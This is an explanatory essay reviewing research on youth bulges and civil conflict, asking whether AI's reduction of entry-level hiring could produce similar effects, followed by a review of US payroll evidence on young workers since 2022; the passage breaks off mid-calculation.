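# Entry-level job losses from AI and the youth-bulge theory of civil conflict

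## Youth bulges, entry-level work and the argument that joins them

A youth bulge is an unusually large share of young people in a country's adult population. Since the 1960s, some historians and political scientists have argued that countries with youth bulges are more prone to rebellion and civil war. Many of them argue that these countries had more young people looking for work than their economies could employ, and that some of those without work took up arms.

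That explanation could also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which can now do much of the work that firms used to give beginners in fields such as software and law. If firms respond by hiring fewer beginners, a generation of ordinary size could face the same shortage of openings as a very large one. Scholars disagree about which features of some very large generations led to violence, so it is unclear whether a smaller generation facing that shortage would react the same way.

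### Measuring a youth bulge

The usual measure of a youth bulge is the youth share, the number of people aged 15 to 24 divided by the number aged 15 and over. Henrik Urdal, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), did much of the modern statistical work on the subject. His *A Clash of Generations?* (Urdal 2012) gives a median youth share of 15% for developed countries in 2000, with almost none above 17%. In 44 developing countries, the share was 35% or more.

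The choice of denominator changes which countries appear to have a youth bulge. Several prominent writers divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children. Suppose two countries each have 100 people, 20 of them aged 15 to 24, but the first has 45 children under 15 and the second has 20. Young people make up 20% of the population in both countries, but 36% of adults in the first and 25% in the second. Urdal prefers the adult denominator because most theories of youth revolt concern competition between younger and older people for the same positions, and children are not yet in that competition. Including children understates the bulge where birth rates remain high, as they did in much of sub-Saharan Africa in 2000.

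Definitions vary in other ways too. *Age structure and political violence* (Weber, 2019) uses ages 15 to 29. A "20% youth bulge" in one book may therefore be a 36% one in another.

### Where the idea came from

*Youth as a Force in the Modern World* (Moller, 1968) treated the number of young people as an independent influence on politics. *The Devil in the Demographics* (Urdal, 2004) recounts two historical cases. Before the French Revolution of 1789, a rapid fall in infant mortality had produced unusually large young cohorts. In Germany, the economic depression hit the largest youth cohorts the country had ever had, and Moller connected this with the rise of Nazism. Germany had both a large young generation and a shortage of jobs, so this case alone cannot show which of the two mattered.

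Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to be more systematic. *Population dynamics and international violence* (1974) reviews the literature and then examines whether population change influenced violence in the developing world. *Population dynamics and local conflict* (1974) summarises the comparison, which covered 45 conflicts since the Second World War. Choucri also considered unemployment central, and thought that a large cohort reaching working age during an economic decline was likely to despair and turn to violence.

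According to *Angry Young Men, Veiled Young Women*, The Corner House's critical briefing on the theory's history, the geographer Gary Fuller developed the formal version in 1985 while a visiting scholar at the US Central Intelligence Agency. Fuller wanted a tool for predicting unrest, and set the warning level at the point where young people make up 20% of the population. The Corner House objects that the theory reflects prejudices about race, sex and age, since it treats large numbers of young men in poor countries as a security threat.

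In the academic version with the longest historical reach, the sociologist Jack Goldstone argued in *Population and Security* (2002) that most major revolutions, from the English Revolution of the seventeenth century to those of the twentieth-century developing world, occurred where youth bulges were exceptionally large. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the idea famous in *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), where he described the young as "the protagonists of protest, instability, reform, and revolution". He noted that young people reached 20% of Iran's population in the late 1970s, just before its revolution, and 20% of Algeria's in the early 1990s, as an Islamist party was winning elections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the youth bulge became a popular explanation for terrorism and for instability in the Arab world.

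### Why a large generation might fight

Researchers usually give two accounts. One concerns the price of recruits. Paul Collier, a former research director at the World Bank, assumes that a rebel force must grow quickly to survive, which is hard when employers are competing for the same young men. The income a person gives up by joining an armed group or a riot is their opportunity cost. A rebel group would therefore have to offer more to an electrician with a steady job than to a labourer who finds work two days a week.

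A youth bulge can make recruits cheaper in two ways. It enlarges the pool of people with little to lose, because young people generally have low earnings. It may also reduce what each of them can earn, because many people of the same age compete for the same jobs, an effect called cohort crowding. The economist Diane Macunovich, whom Urdal cites, states that, other things being equal, the members of a birth cohort generally fare worse the larger it is relative to others.

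The other account concerns motive. A grievance is a felt injustice, such as exclusion from work or politics, that gives people a reason to revolt. Poverty alone seldom produces one. The political scientist Ted Gurr traced grievances to relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they deserve and what they have. A generation much larger than its parents' faces too few school places, too few jobs, and too few openings in politics, especially under autocrats who admit hardly any newcomers. In the main path Urdal describes, a youth bulge raises the supply of labour, many of the new job-seekers fail to find work, and unemployment creates grievances that may lead to conflict.

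In practice the accounts overlap, since a jobless young man may be both cheap to recruit and angry, but they differ on education. On Collier's reasoning, a graduate has better prospects than a school-leaver, so has more to lose and should be harder to recruit. Writers in the grievance tradition reply that a graduate without a suitable job has fallen further short of expectations. This disagreement matters for AI because many of the jobs now at risk, in law and software for example, go to graduates.

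Neither low pay nor anger is enough to start a war. Far more populations are aggrieved than rebel, as proponents of the grievance account generally accept. Urdal argues that people also need a shared identity before they will fight together, and that age is a weak one; violent conflicts between groups divided only by age are rare. Goldstone argues that popular discontent leads to large-scale conflict only if part of the elite is willing to lead and connect the discontented, and if the state is vulnerable, for instance because it is short of money.

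### Armed conflict, onset and unrest

"Violence" covers events that have little in common. The standard data on armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and PRIO, which define it as an armed dispute over territory or over who governs, with a state's government on at least one side and at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. This low threshold includes small insurgencies as well as wars that kill thousands, and Urdal did not separate the two in his 2004 analysis.

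Onset is the first year of a new conflict. Researchers studying why conflicts begin score a country 1 in that year and 0 in each year of peace. They drop the later years of the same conflict because a country at war last year is likely to be at war this year whatever its age structure. A theory of onset therefore does not explain why some wars last a long time.

Unrest means riots, violent demonstrations and mass protest that fall short of armed conflict. It can involve far more people than an insurgency and can bring down governments. Joining an insurgency means giving up months or years of income and risking death, so the jobs available could plausibly affect the decision. The recruitment-cost argument applies much less to unrest, because a protester may give up only an evening, which even someone with a good job can do. Grievance might well be enough to cause mass protest without leading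 to armed rebellion, which also requires weapons, money and a refuge from the state.

A factor that raises the risk of riots may not raise the risk of civil war, and vice versa. For this reason, Urdal (2006), in *A Clash of Generations?*, ran separate tests on armed conflict for 1950–2000 and on terrorism and rioting for 1984–95. Forecasts about AI and "instability" need to specify which of these outcomes they cover. Peaceful protest should also be treated separately, because a large march may show that people still expect the political system to respond.

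### Too many entrants or too few openings

In economic terms, a youth bulge is a supply shock, a change in how many people seek work. Huntington, for example, projected that between 1990 and about 2010 the number of people entering the job market would rise by 30% in Tunisia, about 50% in Algeria, Egypt and Morocco, and more than 100% in Syria.

The loss of entry-level jobs to AI would be a demand shock, a change in how many workers employers want at the going wage. Entry-level jobs are open to people with little experience, who learn there what later jobs require. *Youth Lockout* (2025), an essay on AI and the labour market, explains why a fall in demand for labour would reach these jobs first. Firms are slow to dismiss existing staff even when software can do their work, because mass layoffs are disruptive, unpopular and often illegal. A hiring freeze is much easier, and it saves the cost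 of screening applicants and training people who will not be productive for some time. One of the essay's examples is IBM, whose chief executive said in 2023 that the company would stop hiring for roles AI could do. He estimated that about 30% of 26,000 back-office posts, or nearly 8,000 jobs, would fall into that category over five years. The people who would have filled those jobs do not appear in any count of layoffs.

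The two shocks can look identical to a single applicant. Suppose a town has 100 starter jobs and 100 school-leavers each year. If 25 more school-leavers arrive, or if 20 of the jobs disappear, there are five applicants for every four jobs. But across the town, extra workers tend to lower pay and raise total employment, since some employers hire more people at the lower wage, while a fall in demand for workers lowers both.

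Goldstone's general principle is that trouble arises from a "persistent mismatch" between employment prospects and the size and nature of the labour force. He had growing populations and expanding universities in mind, but job losses can also create such a mismatch.

### The argument in four links

The case for expecting AI job losses to have the effects of a youth bulge consists of four claims:

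1. AI removes entry-level jobs, and the economy does not replace them with other jobs that beginners can get.
2. This puts young people in the position they would occupy if their cohort were much larger.
3. Joblessness is what made large cohorts violent.
4. The relation between large cohorts and violence holds in the countries that AI affects.

The argument needs all four claims to be true. Purely for illustration, someone who gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about 24%. If any claim is false, the history of youth bulges is the wrong evidence for judging the danger of mass youth unemployment, though the danger could still be real.

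Payroll records can help show whether AI is removing entry-level jobs. Comparing such losses with the effect of a larger cohort is partly arithmetic, as in the town with its school-leavers, but it also depends on how long each kind of job shortage lasts and whether young people can escape it by changing occupation.

Much of the dispute is about joblessness, but a large cohort also differs from a small one in other ways. It has more young men of fighting age, crowds the schools, and puts pressure on a political system in which older people hold the offices. A fall in hiring reproduces only the crowding in the job market. On the recruitment account, it lowers each young person's opportunity cost but adds nobody to the pool of potential recruits. If numbers were the main cause of conflict, a cohort of ordinary size without jobs would be much less dangerous than an exceptionally large one with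 the same unemployment rate. *Youth Lockout* predicts anger rather than revolt, and describes most young people as dependent and powerless, with ageing electorates slow to vote for relief.

Finally, the evidence on youth bulges and the evidence on junior hiring come mostly from different countries. Urdal's estimates that conflict risk rises with the youth share draw heavily on poor countries with young populations and, often, weak states. The law and technology firms that *Youth Lockout* describes as cutting junior hiring are mostly in rich countries, where the typical youth share was 15% in 2000. Large youth shares are also unlikely to last in most of the developing world. In the United Nations projections that Urdal used in 2012, sub-Saharan Africa is the only region still above 25% in 2050, and the others are at around 15% or below. A youth bulge and AI job losses could still occur together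 in a young country that has a fragile government and has come to rely on office work that AI can do.

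## Large young cohorts and the risk of civil conflict

Early work on youth bulges could not show whether they raise the risk of war. In a review of 45 conflicts, Choucri judged that a large youth cohort had played a minor part in ten and a crucial part in none. But the review included no peaceful countries for comparison, and many of those may have had equally young populations. Around 2000, researchers began to test the idea statistically, using several decades of data from most of the world's countries. Several found that armed conflict breaks out more often where the population is young. They disagree about how to measure a young population, which kinds of conflict it affects, and whether it matters in itself or merely accompanies poverty.

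### How much the risk rises with the youth share

Urdal's 2004 analysis covers independent states from 1950 to 2000, along with colonies and other dependencies of at least 150,000 people. It contains 207 onsets, so a new conflict began in roughly 2% of the country-years. Urdal used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of a yes-or-no event change with one factor while the others stay fixed:

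ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (youth share) + (terms for the other factors)

Here p is the probability that a conflict begins in a given year. For independent states, Urdal estimated b at 0.066, so each extra percentage point of youth share multiplies the odds by about 1.07. Odds and risk are almost the same for such a rare event, so the risk also rises by about 7%. When Urdal included colonies and dependencies, the rise was about 5%.

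Young countries also tend to be poor, and poor countries have more wars, so the choice of control variables matters a great deal. Urdal measured development by the infant mortality rate because it reflects health care, education and living standards and is available for almost every country. The model also includes population size, economic growth over the previous five years, and regime type, on a scale from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Finally, it accounts for past wars, because a country that has just emerged from one is much more likely to have another. Urdal assumed that this extra risk halves about every three years.

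The better-known 2006 version gives a somewhat smaller effect. Urdal later summarised it as a rise in onset risk of more than 4% for every percentage point of youth share, after allowing for development, democracy and conflict history. At a youth share above 35%, the risk is 150% higher than in a country with the age structure of a typical developed one. The two figures are consistent, because a rise of 4.7% per point, compounded over the 20 points between 15% and 35%, multiplies the risk by 2.5. If a country with few young people had a 1% chance of a new conflict each year, an otherwise similar country with a very large youth bulge would have a 2.5% chance.

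Two of Urdal's other results limit what this average can tell us. In 2004, Urdal ran the model separately for the Cold War and for 1990–2000. Before 1990, each point of youth share raised the risk by about 8%. After 1990, the estimate was slightly negative, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8% per point to a rise of about 4%. An effect as large as the Cold War one therefore looks unlikely in the later period, though the period is too short to prove that the link had gone. In *The Demographics of Political Violence*, a 2007 talk at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Urdal also described the finding as robust for low-intensity conflict but not for wars, so the evidence for a youth-bulge effect comes mainly from small insurgencies.

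### Dividing by everyone or only by adults

Two of the most influential statistical studies of civil war found no effect of youth bulges. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published one in 2003, and Collier and the economist Anke Hoeffler published the other in 2004. Both studies divided the number of people aged 15 to 24 by the total population. Urdal attributes the lack of an effect to that denominator.

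Measuring young people as a share of the total population rather than of adults can change which of two countries appears to have the larger youth bulge. Suppose that out of every 100 people, Country A has 48 children, 19 young people and 33 older adults, while Country B has 25 children, 21 young people and 54 older adults. Young people are 19% of the population in A and 21% in B, but 37% of adults in A and 28% in B. If conflicts break out mostly in countries like A, a researcher who uses the total population will find little connection between youth and conflict, or even a negative one.

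To test this explanation, Urdal put Collier's measure into the 2004 model and left almost everything else unchanged. The youth effect was no longer statistically significant. Urdal called the result "clearly insignificant", which is rather strong. In the two versions reported, the estimate was still positive, and the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance was about 8% and 9%, against the usual cut-off of 5%. Other versions gave weaker results. The denominator probably explains much of the disagreement, but Collier's measure makes the link harder to detect and doesn't show that there is none. Ludwig (2013), in *Youth Bulge and Mid-Life Moderation*, notes that Collier and Hoeffler later moved towards the idea. Their 2009 article with Dominic Rohner argued for a youth effect, although most of its estimates were not significant even at the 10% level.

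Even when young people are measured against adults, a high youth share often involves no bulge, as Sarah Staveteig pointed out in *The Young and the Restless* (2005). She compared Iraq in 2005 with the United States in 1980. The American age pyramid had a visible swelling where the baby boomers were, and people aged 15 to 29 equalled 55% of those aged 30 and over. Iraq's pyramid simply widened towards the bottom, because each generation had been larger than the one before, and its figure was 91%. By the usual measures, Iraq had the bigger youth bulge. In many poor countries, these measures reflect a long history of high birth rates, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of youth from everything else that accompanies high birth rates.

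Staveteig preferred to compare young people with the older workers whose jobs they will eventually take. Relative cohort size is the number of people aged 15 to 29 divided by the number aged 30 to 54. The idea comes from the economist Richard Easterlin, who argued that members of a large generation struggle to match their parents' standard of living. Staveteig tested it on 174 countries over ten five-year periods between 1950 and 2000, controlling for infant mortality, population size and unsettled political regimes. The average country had a 12% chance of a civil war starting in any five-year period. With everything else equal, the chance was 6% at the smallest relative cohort size in the data and 28% at the largest. For wars in which a non-state group was a main actor, the range was 2% to 38%. The civil wars counted include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year. The ranges also run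 between the extremes of the data, so the risk would differ much less between two countries with a more ordinary difference in age structure.

Like Urdal, Staveteig found no effect when measuring young people as a share of the whole population. Their share of the adult population predicted conflict about as well as relative cohort size did. Staveteig also found that the number of children predicted conflict ten to fifteen years later almost as well as the number of young adults at that later time, which makes it less likely that war itself had produced the unusual age structures.

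### Thresholds, regimes and economic decline

Huntington had argued that societies become especially prone to war once young people reach 20% of the population. Urdal tested for such a threshold in 2004 and did not find one. The risk of conflict did not rise significantly faster at higher youth shares. A model that only distinguished countries where young people exceeded 35% of adults also fit the data less well than one in which risk rose steadily with the youth share. Under the steady-rise model, a country at 36% is only slightly more at risk than one at 34%.

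Urdal also examined whether a youth bulge is more dangerous in some circumstances than in others. The table shows the 2006 results as Urdal presented them in the 2007 talk. "Higher risk" means the circumstance significantly increased the effect of a youth bulge.

| | Armed conflict onset | Terrorism | Riots and violent demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth bulge by itself | Higher risk | Higher risk | Higher risk |
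| With economic decline | Not significant | Higher risk | Not significant |
| With many dependants per worker | Not significant | Not significant | Higher risk |
| With type of regime | Higher risk | Not significant | Not significant |
| With growth in higher education | Not significant | Higher risk | Not significant |

Four of the twelve combinations are statistically significant, more than chance alone would usually produce. But no circumstance increases the risk that a youth bulge poses for more than one kind of violence. If youth bulges worked through one mechanism, such as a shortage of jobs, the pattern would probably be more regular.

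For armed conflict, only the political regime changed the effect of a youth bulge, which was larger in the most autocratic and the most democratic states. Urdal suggests that autocracies give young people a motive by excluding them from politics, and that democracies give them an opportunity by repressing less. This is plausible, but in 2004 Urdal hypothesized that the effect would be stronger in autocracies than in democracies, and found no difference. Urdal fitted the explanation for democracies to the 2006 result, so it needs testing on other data.

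Economic decline matters more for the comparison with AI because it is the closest measure in these models to a shortage of jobs. In 2004, Urdal found that countries with both a youth share above 35% and a shrinking economy had a higher risk of conflict than their youth share alone would predict, by about 80% among independent states and 130% in the full sample. In Urdal's 2006 study, the interaction between youth share and long-term economic decline was significant for terrorism but not for armed conflict.

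The 2004 result may partly reflect how Urdal set up the test. The model had a special marker for young countries with shrinking economies but none for older countries with shrinking economies. It otherwise measured growth on a smooth scale, where a fall from 1% to −1% counts for no more than a fall from 5% to 3%. If recessions are especially dangerous everywhere, the marker for young countries would pick up part of that effect. Consistent with this, the separate effect of economic growth in the full sample almost vanished once Urdal added the marker. Urdal also called the measure crude and thought youth unemployment might have been better. An economy can grow at a healthy rate while firms hire few beginners, so neither result settles whether joblessness links large young cohorts to conflict.

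### Where birth rates are falling

In 2008, Urdal and Bo Malmberg returned to the question with data on 175 states up to 2007, this time separating countries by how fast the number of children under 15 was growing. Where it was growing quickly, large youth bulges were associated with a much higher risk of conflict. Where fertility had fallen so fast that the number was barely growing or was shrinking, the association was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

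Economists explain the difference with what they call the demographic dividend. When a large generation reaches working age and has few children, each worker supports fewer dependants, families can save more, and the economy may grow faster. Several East Asian countries benefited from this. Urdal adds that some countries in the group with falling fertility used this opportunity and others wasted it, which could account for the unclear result.

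Marcus, Islam and Moloney (2008) found a different pattern in *Youth Bulges, Busts, and Doing Business in Violence-Prone Nations*, which examined 127 nations between 1998 and 2005. They expected violence to fall when a bulge was followed by a "bust", a much smaller generation, but it grew. Their data cover only eight years, against more than fifty in Urdal and Malmberg's, so a few wars could have had a large influence. Still, the calming effect of falling birth rates is less certain than the idea of a dividend suggests.

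If Urdal and Malmberg are right, a large young generation raises the risk of civil conflict only in countries where a still larger generation is growing up behind it. Few of the countries where AI is now taking over office work fit that description, since birth rates there have mostly been low for decades.

### Revolutions and separatist wars

The researchers discussed so far mostly counted all internal conflicts together. Yair and Miodownik (2016), in *Youth bulge and civil war*, separated ethnic wars from non-ethnic ones, using extended versions of three existing datasets. Youth bulges raised the risk of non-ethnic wars and had no effect on ethnic ones. Yair and Miodownik argue that we should expect this if large cohorts lead to war by worsening young people's economic prospects. On that view, poverty might draw recruits to a rebellion over who governs, while people who fight for an ethnic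 group have reasons that depend less on the job market.

Their result supports the economic account of youth bulges, but only indirectly, because it is based on which wars are linked to age structure rather than on income. It also contradicts a 1998 finding by the State Failure Task Force, an American research group, that youth bulges increased the risk of ethnic conflict in particular. Urdal notes that other scholars criticised how that group chose its cases.

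The demographer Richard Cincotta, who had promoted the youth-bulge theory, asked whether the same split appeared in countries with recent wars and how it changed as populations aged. *Separatist Conflicts Persist, While Revolutions Just "Age Away"* (Cincotta, 2018) groups countries into a youthful phase, with a median age up to 25, an intermediate phase, from 26 to 35, and a mature phase, from 36 to 45. Using the UCDP/PRIO data, Cincotta classified conflicts over who governs as revolutions and conflicts over territory as mostly separatist.

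The risk of revolutionary conflict was highest in youthful countries and fell steeply in the intermediate phase, whatever the country's recent history. The risk of separatist conflict hardly changed as countries aged. Several separatist wars, mostly in Asia, began when the country was young and continued after it had become middle-aged. In another 2018 article, *Age-structure and Intra-state Conflict*, Cincotta observed that a new conflict over the central government rarely starts in a peaceful country whose median age is above 30. Most rich countries passed that median age some time ago.

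National figures can hide the ages of the people fighting. According to Sustainable Security's *Minority Youth Bulges and the Future of Intrastate Conflict*, the minorities in several separatist wars, including those in Turkey, Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Russia, were younger than the majority. A youth bulge may therefore have contributed to some of these wars without showing up in the country's overall youth share. Estimating how often this happens requires age data for each ethnic group, which many countries at war do not collect.

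Cincotta also defended the theory against Marc Sommers, a researcher on African youth. In 2011, Sommers had argued that the theory misrepresents the great majority of young men, who never fight, and had listed seven youthful African countries whose wars had ended in settlements. Cincotta found that four of the seven had internal conflicts again between 2012 and 2016. Over that period, the group spent 31% of its country-years in conflict, against 23% for youthful countries worldwide. Both writers have a point, since youthful countries relapse into conflict fairly often but spent about three-quarters of those five years without internal conflict.

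### Using drought to isolate the size of a cohort

All these comparisons have the same weakness. Something else, such as bad government, may cause both high birth rates and wars, and wars also change the age structure. Flückiger and Ludwig (2017), in *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict*, tried to get round this with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes the suspected cause and has no other route to the outcome. They used droughts in sub-Saharan Africa. The reasoning has four steps:

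1. Most farming in the region depends on rain. In a drought, harvests fail, families eat less and spend less on health care, and more infants die.
2. Fifteen to nineteen years later, the country has fewer people aged 15 to 19 than it would otherwise have had.
3. Nobody chose when the drought would happen, and it has little to do with the politics of the later period. This part of the variation in cohort size is therefore close to random.
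4. If conflict is less common when drought-thinned cohorts are in their late teens, the size of the cohort is the likely reason, as long as the old drought affects present conflict in no other way.

Flückiger and Ludwig found that a 1% increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised the probability that a country was in conflict by 2.3 percentage points, and the probability of a new conflict by 1.2 points. They found no effect for people aged 10 to 14 or 20 to 24. In their abstract, they describe the added risk as one of low-intensity conflict, which is consistent with Urdal's remark about wars.

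The calculation is easier to follow in Ludwig's earlier paper, which used birth-year rainfall instead of drought and counted only men, from 1960 to 2009. Ten per cent more rain in a given year was associated, seventeen years later, with about 0.4% more men aged 15 to 19 and a rise of about 0.55 percentage points in the chance of a new conflict. Dividing the second number by the first gives Ludwig's estimate that 1% more young men raises the chance of a new conflict by about 1.4 percentage points.

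The method's main weakness is that rainfall explains only a small part of the differences in cohort size, so the division is by a small, uncertain number and can produce a large, unreliable one. Statisticians usually want the F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, to be above 10, but Ludwig's was about 6. Ludwig used a significance test that remains valid with weak instruments, which helps to show that an effect exists but does little to establish its size.

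This effect is hard to believe because it is so much larger than Urdal's. Suppose that young people make up 36 of every 100 adults, that 20 of them are aged 15 to 19, and that the yearly risk of a new conflict is 4%. A 1% increase in the number of 15- to 19-year-olds would raise the youth share by about 0.13 percentage points. The risk would then rise to about 4.02% on Urdal's 2006 estimate and to 5.2% on Flückiger and Ludwig's. Sudden changes in a cohort's size may matter more than lasting differences between countries, and African countries may be more sensitive than others, but a gap this large suggests that the drought method overstates the effect.

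The evidence that some effect exists is stronger. Ludwig tested rainfall in 31 years, from 29 years before the conflict to the year after it, and found a significant link with new conflicts only for rain 17 and 19 years earlier. Both fall within the range the theory predicts, 15 to 19 years, and two results scattered at random would both land there only about 2% of the time. However, rain 15, 16 and 18 years earlier had no clear effect, which is odd if cohort size is what matters.

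Past rainfall might also affect conflict in ways other than by changing the number of young men. *Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk* (Brueckner 2010) had already used drought to study the effect of total population in 37 sub-Saharan countries, so drought does not obviously isolate one age group. Ludwig found that, after controlling for men aged 15 to 19, rain in their birth years did not predict the size of the rest of the population, later income or democracy. Children born in years of good rain may still have been better fed and grown up stronger or better schooled, which could raise or lower the risk of conflict.

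The lack of an effect at ages 20 to 24 is harder to fit into the theory. Ludwig describes a pool of potential recruits that men enter in their late teens and leave in their mid-forties, so a large cohort should keep the risk high for decades, including its members' early twenties. The result fits better with a risk that arises when a cohort leaves school and looks for its first work all at once. That would make it more relevant to the loss of starter jobs. But in rural Africa this happens in the late teens and the work is mostly farming, whereas many of the office jobs exposed to AI go to graduates in their twenties.

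### Youth, poverty and high birth rates

Controlling for poverty only partly separates the effect of a young population from the effects of other causes. In Urdal's 2004 data, youth share and infant mortality have a correlation of 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean that they always rise together, and less democratic countries also tend to be younger. Infant mortality is an incomplete measure of what makes a poor country prone to war. It is a poor guide to police corruption or weak army control of the countryside, and any such factor that is more common where birth rates are high will make a young population look more dangerous than it is.

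Ludwig points to further problems with the youth share itself. War may kill the old and the very young in greater numbers, which would raise the youth share in countries that have recently fought. In some African countries, AIDS also raised the youth share by killing many people in their thirties, but those deaths may have left more jobs for the young.

Comparing a country with itself at different times avoids some of this, because its geography and colonial past stay the same. In a second 2005 paper, *Relative cohort size and the risk of civil war, 1961-2001*, Staveteig looked at changes in age structure instead of levels, and the link with new civil wars survived a variety of controls. Weber, using data on 183 countries from 1996 to 2015, found that deaths from terrorism and internal conflict generally fell within a country as its youth ratio fell, which is some reason to doubt that the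 link ended with the Cold War. Urdal found a similar pattern within India, where armed conflict between 1956 and 2002 was more likely in states with more young people, especially if men greatly outnumbered women. Indian states share a national government and constitution, so those cannot explain the difference between them.

Falling birth rates still complicate these comparisons. As a country's youth ratio falls, it usually becomes richer, its schools improve and women have fewer children, and these changes could reduce violence by themselves. Only the drought method avoids this problem, but it applies to one region and gives improbable numbers. A large young generation probably does add to the risk of small internal conflicts in poor countries with high birth rates, though nobody has measured well by how much. There is no good evidence that it does so in countries where fertility has fallen.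 In the United States, relative cohort size peaked in 1975, at almost one person aged 15 to 29 for every person aged 30 to 54. The baby boomers' arrival coincided with years of upheaval, but not with a civil war. Staveteig expected the average least-developed country to stay above the US peak until 2035.

Even where the effect is real, these models cannot show what causes it. Staveteig used cohort size as a stand-in for young people's prospects because youth unemployment is hard to measure in the developing world, and Urdal relied on economic growth. The age data would look the same whether the violence came from a shortage of jobs, the number of young men or crowded schools.

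## What has happened to entry-level jobs since 2022

The comparison with youth bulges depends on the claim that AI is removing entry-level jobs and that no other jobs open to young people are replacing them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American firms have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, and the share of young adults with a job has hardly changed.

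### Payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The August 2026 revision follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The sample is large enough to follow 22- to 25-year-olds within a single occupation, which household surveys do poorly. But it includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and overrepresents the occupations where AI is most useful, so it is not representative of the whole economy.

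An AI-exposed occupation is one in which current AI systems can do or speed up many of the tasks. The main exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated each occupation's tasks in 2024. A task counts in full if the language model GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would need extra software to do so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these scores to divide occupations into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while stock clerks and home health aides are near the least exposed end. The scores measure what GPT-4 could do in principle, so an occupation can score highly even if few people in it use AI.

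Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. Had their employment grown as fast as that of their less-exposed peers, there would have been 110. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

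Part of this figure comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of jobs lost. That growth may include young people who could not find work in the exposed occupations. Someone who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, so the gap counts that person twice. Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%. If young workers had kept the same mix of occupations, there would have been 98 in exposed occupations for every 100 at the start. The actual number was about 9% below that.

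That total matters more for the comparison with a youth bulge than the 19% does. Exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group in November 2022, so an 11% fall there cut the group's total employment by about six percentage points, and growth in other occupations made up about four of them. Young people fell behind other workers, since employment over the same period grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 11% among people aged 35 to 40. But in these records, young people have moved into other jobs much more than they have lost work.

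The fall came from reduced hiring. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, became less common in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the others. *Youth Lockout* predicted this pattern, in which firms keep their existing staff but hire fewer new workers. Pay has adjusted little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relation between exposure and starting salary for young new hires, although their data exclude bonuses and shares.

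Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Young people's employment fell where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Their employment did not fall consistently where users mostly work alongside the model. A general shortage of jobs would not obviously produce that difference.

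### How firm the 19% is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Three of their own checks show why. Without controls, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. One check controlled for the proportion of graduates in each occupation, which halved the estimate to 9 points and left it only marginally significant. The 18-point estimate is nearer the truth if AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach, because the control then removes part of AI's own effect. The 9-point estimate is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic.

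Earlier trends also make AI's effect harder to isolate. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when people could do much of the work from home. Their relative position rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which leaves about 17 points that AI or other causes could explain.

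The payroll sample also gives a much larger gap than national surveys do. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP records and about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement, but it is still risky to apply the 19% to the whole country. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that its estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

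The gap has nevertheless kept growing. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. On 21 October 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, showed that the declines in exposed occupations had deepened. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the latest year and that of young men by 3.1%, compared with average annual falls of 4.5% and 2.5% since ChatGPT's release. However, employment of young women in the least exposed fifth also fell, by 3.6%, after growing by an average of 1.3% a year. AI is unlikely to explain that fall, which suggests that the market for young workers in general has weakened too.

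### Government records and earlier recessions

Administrative data avoid the bias in ADP's client list. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which the Census Bureau compiles from records matching employers to employees. The QWI identify each worker's industry but not occupation, so a programmer at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. The pattern appears in most sectors, so a slump among technology companies cannot fully explain it.

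Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of November 2026, asked whether the same thing had happened before. They applied one classification of exposed industries to the same QWI records for three periods: the 2001 recession and its aftermath, the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath, and the years from 2022 to the end of 2025. For each they calculated a triple difference. This takes the change in young people's employment in exposed industries, subtracts the change in other industries, and then subtracts the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. With changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small, the recent calculation is

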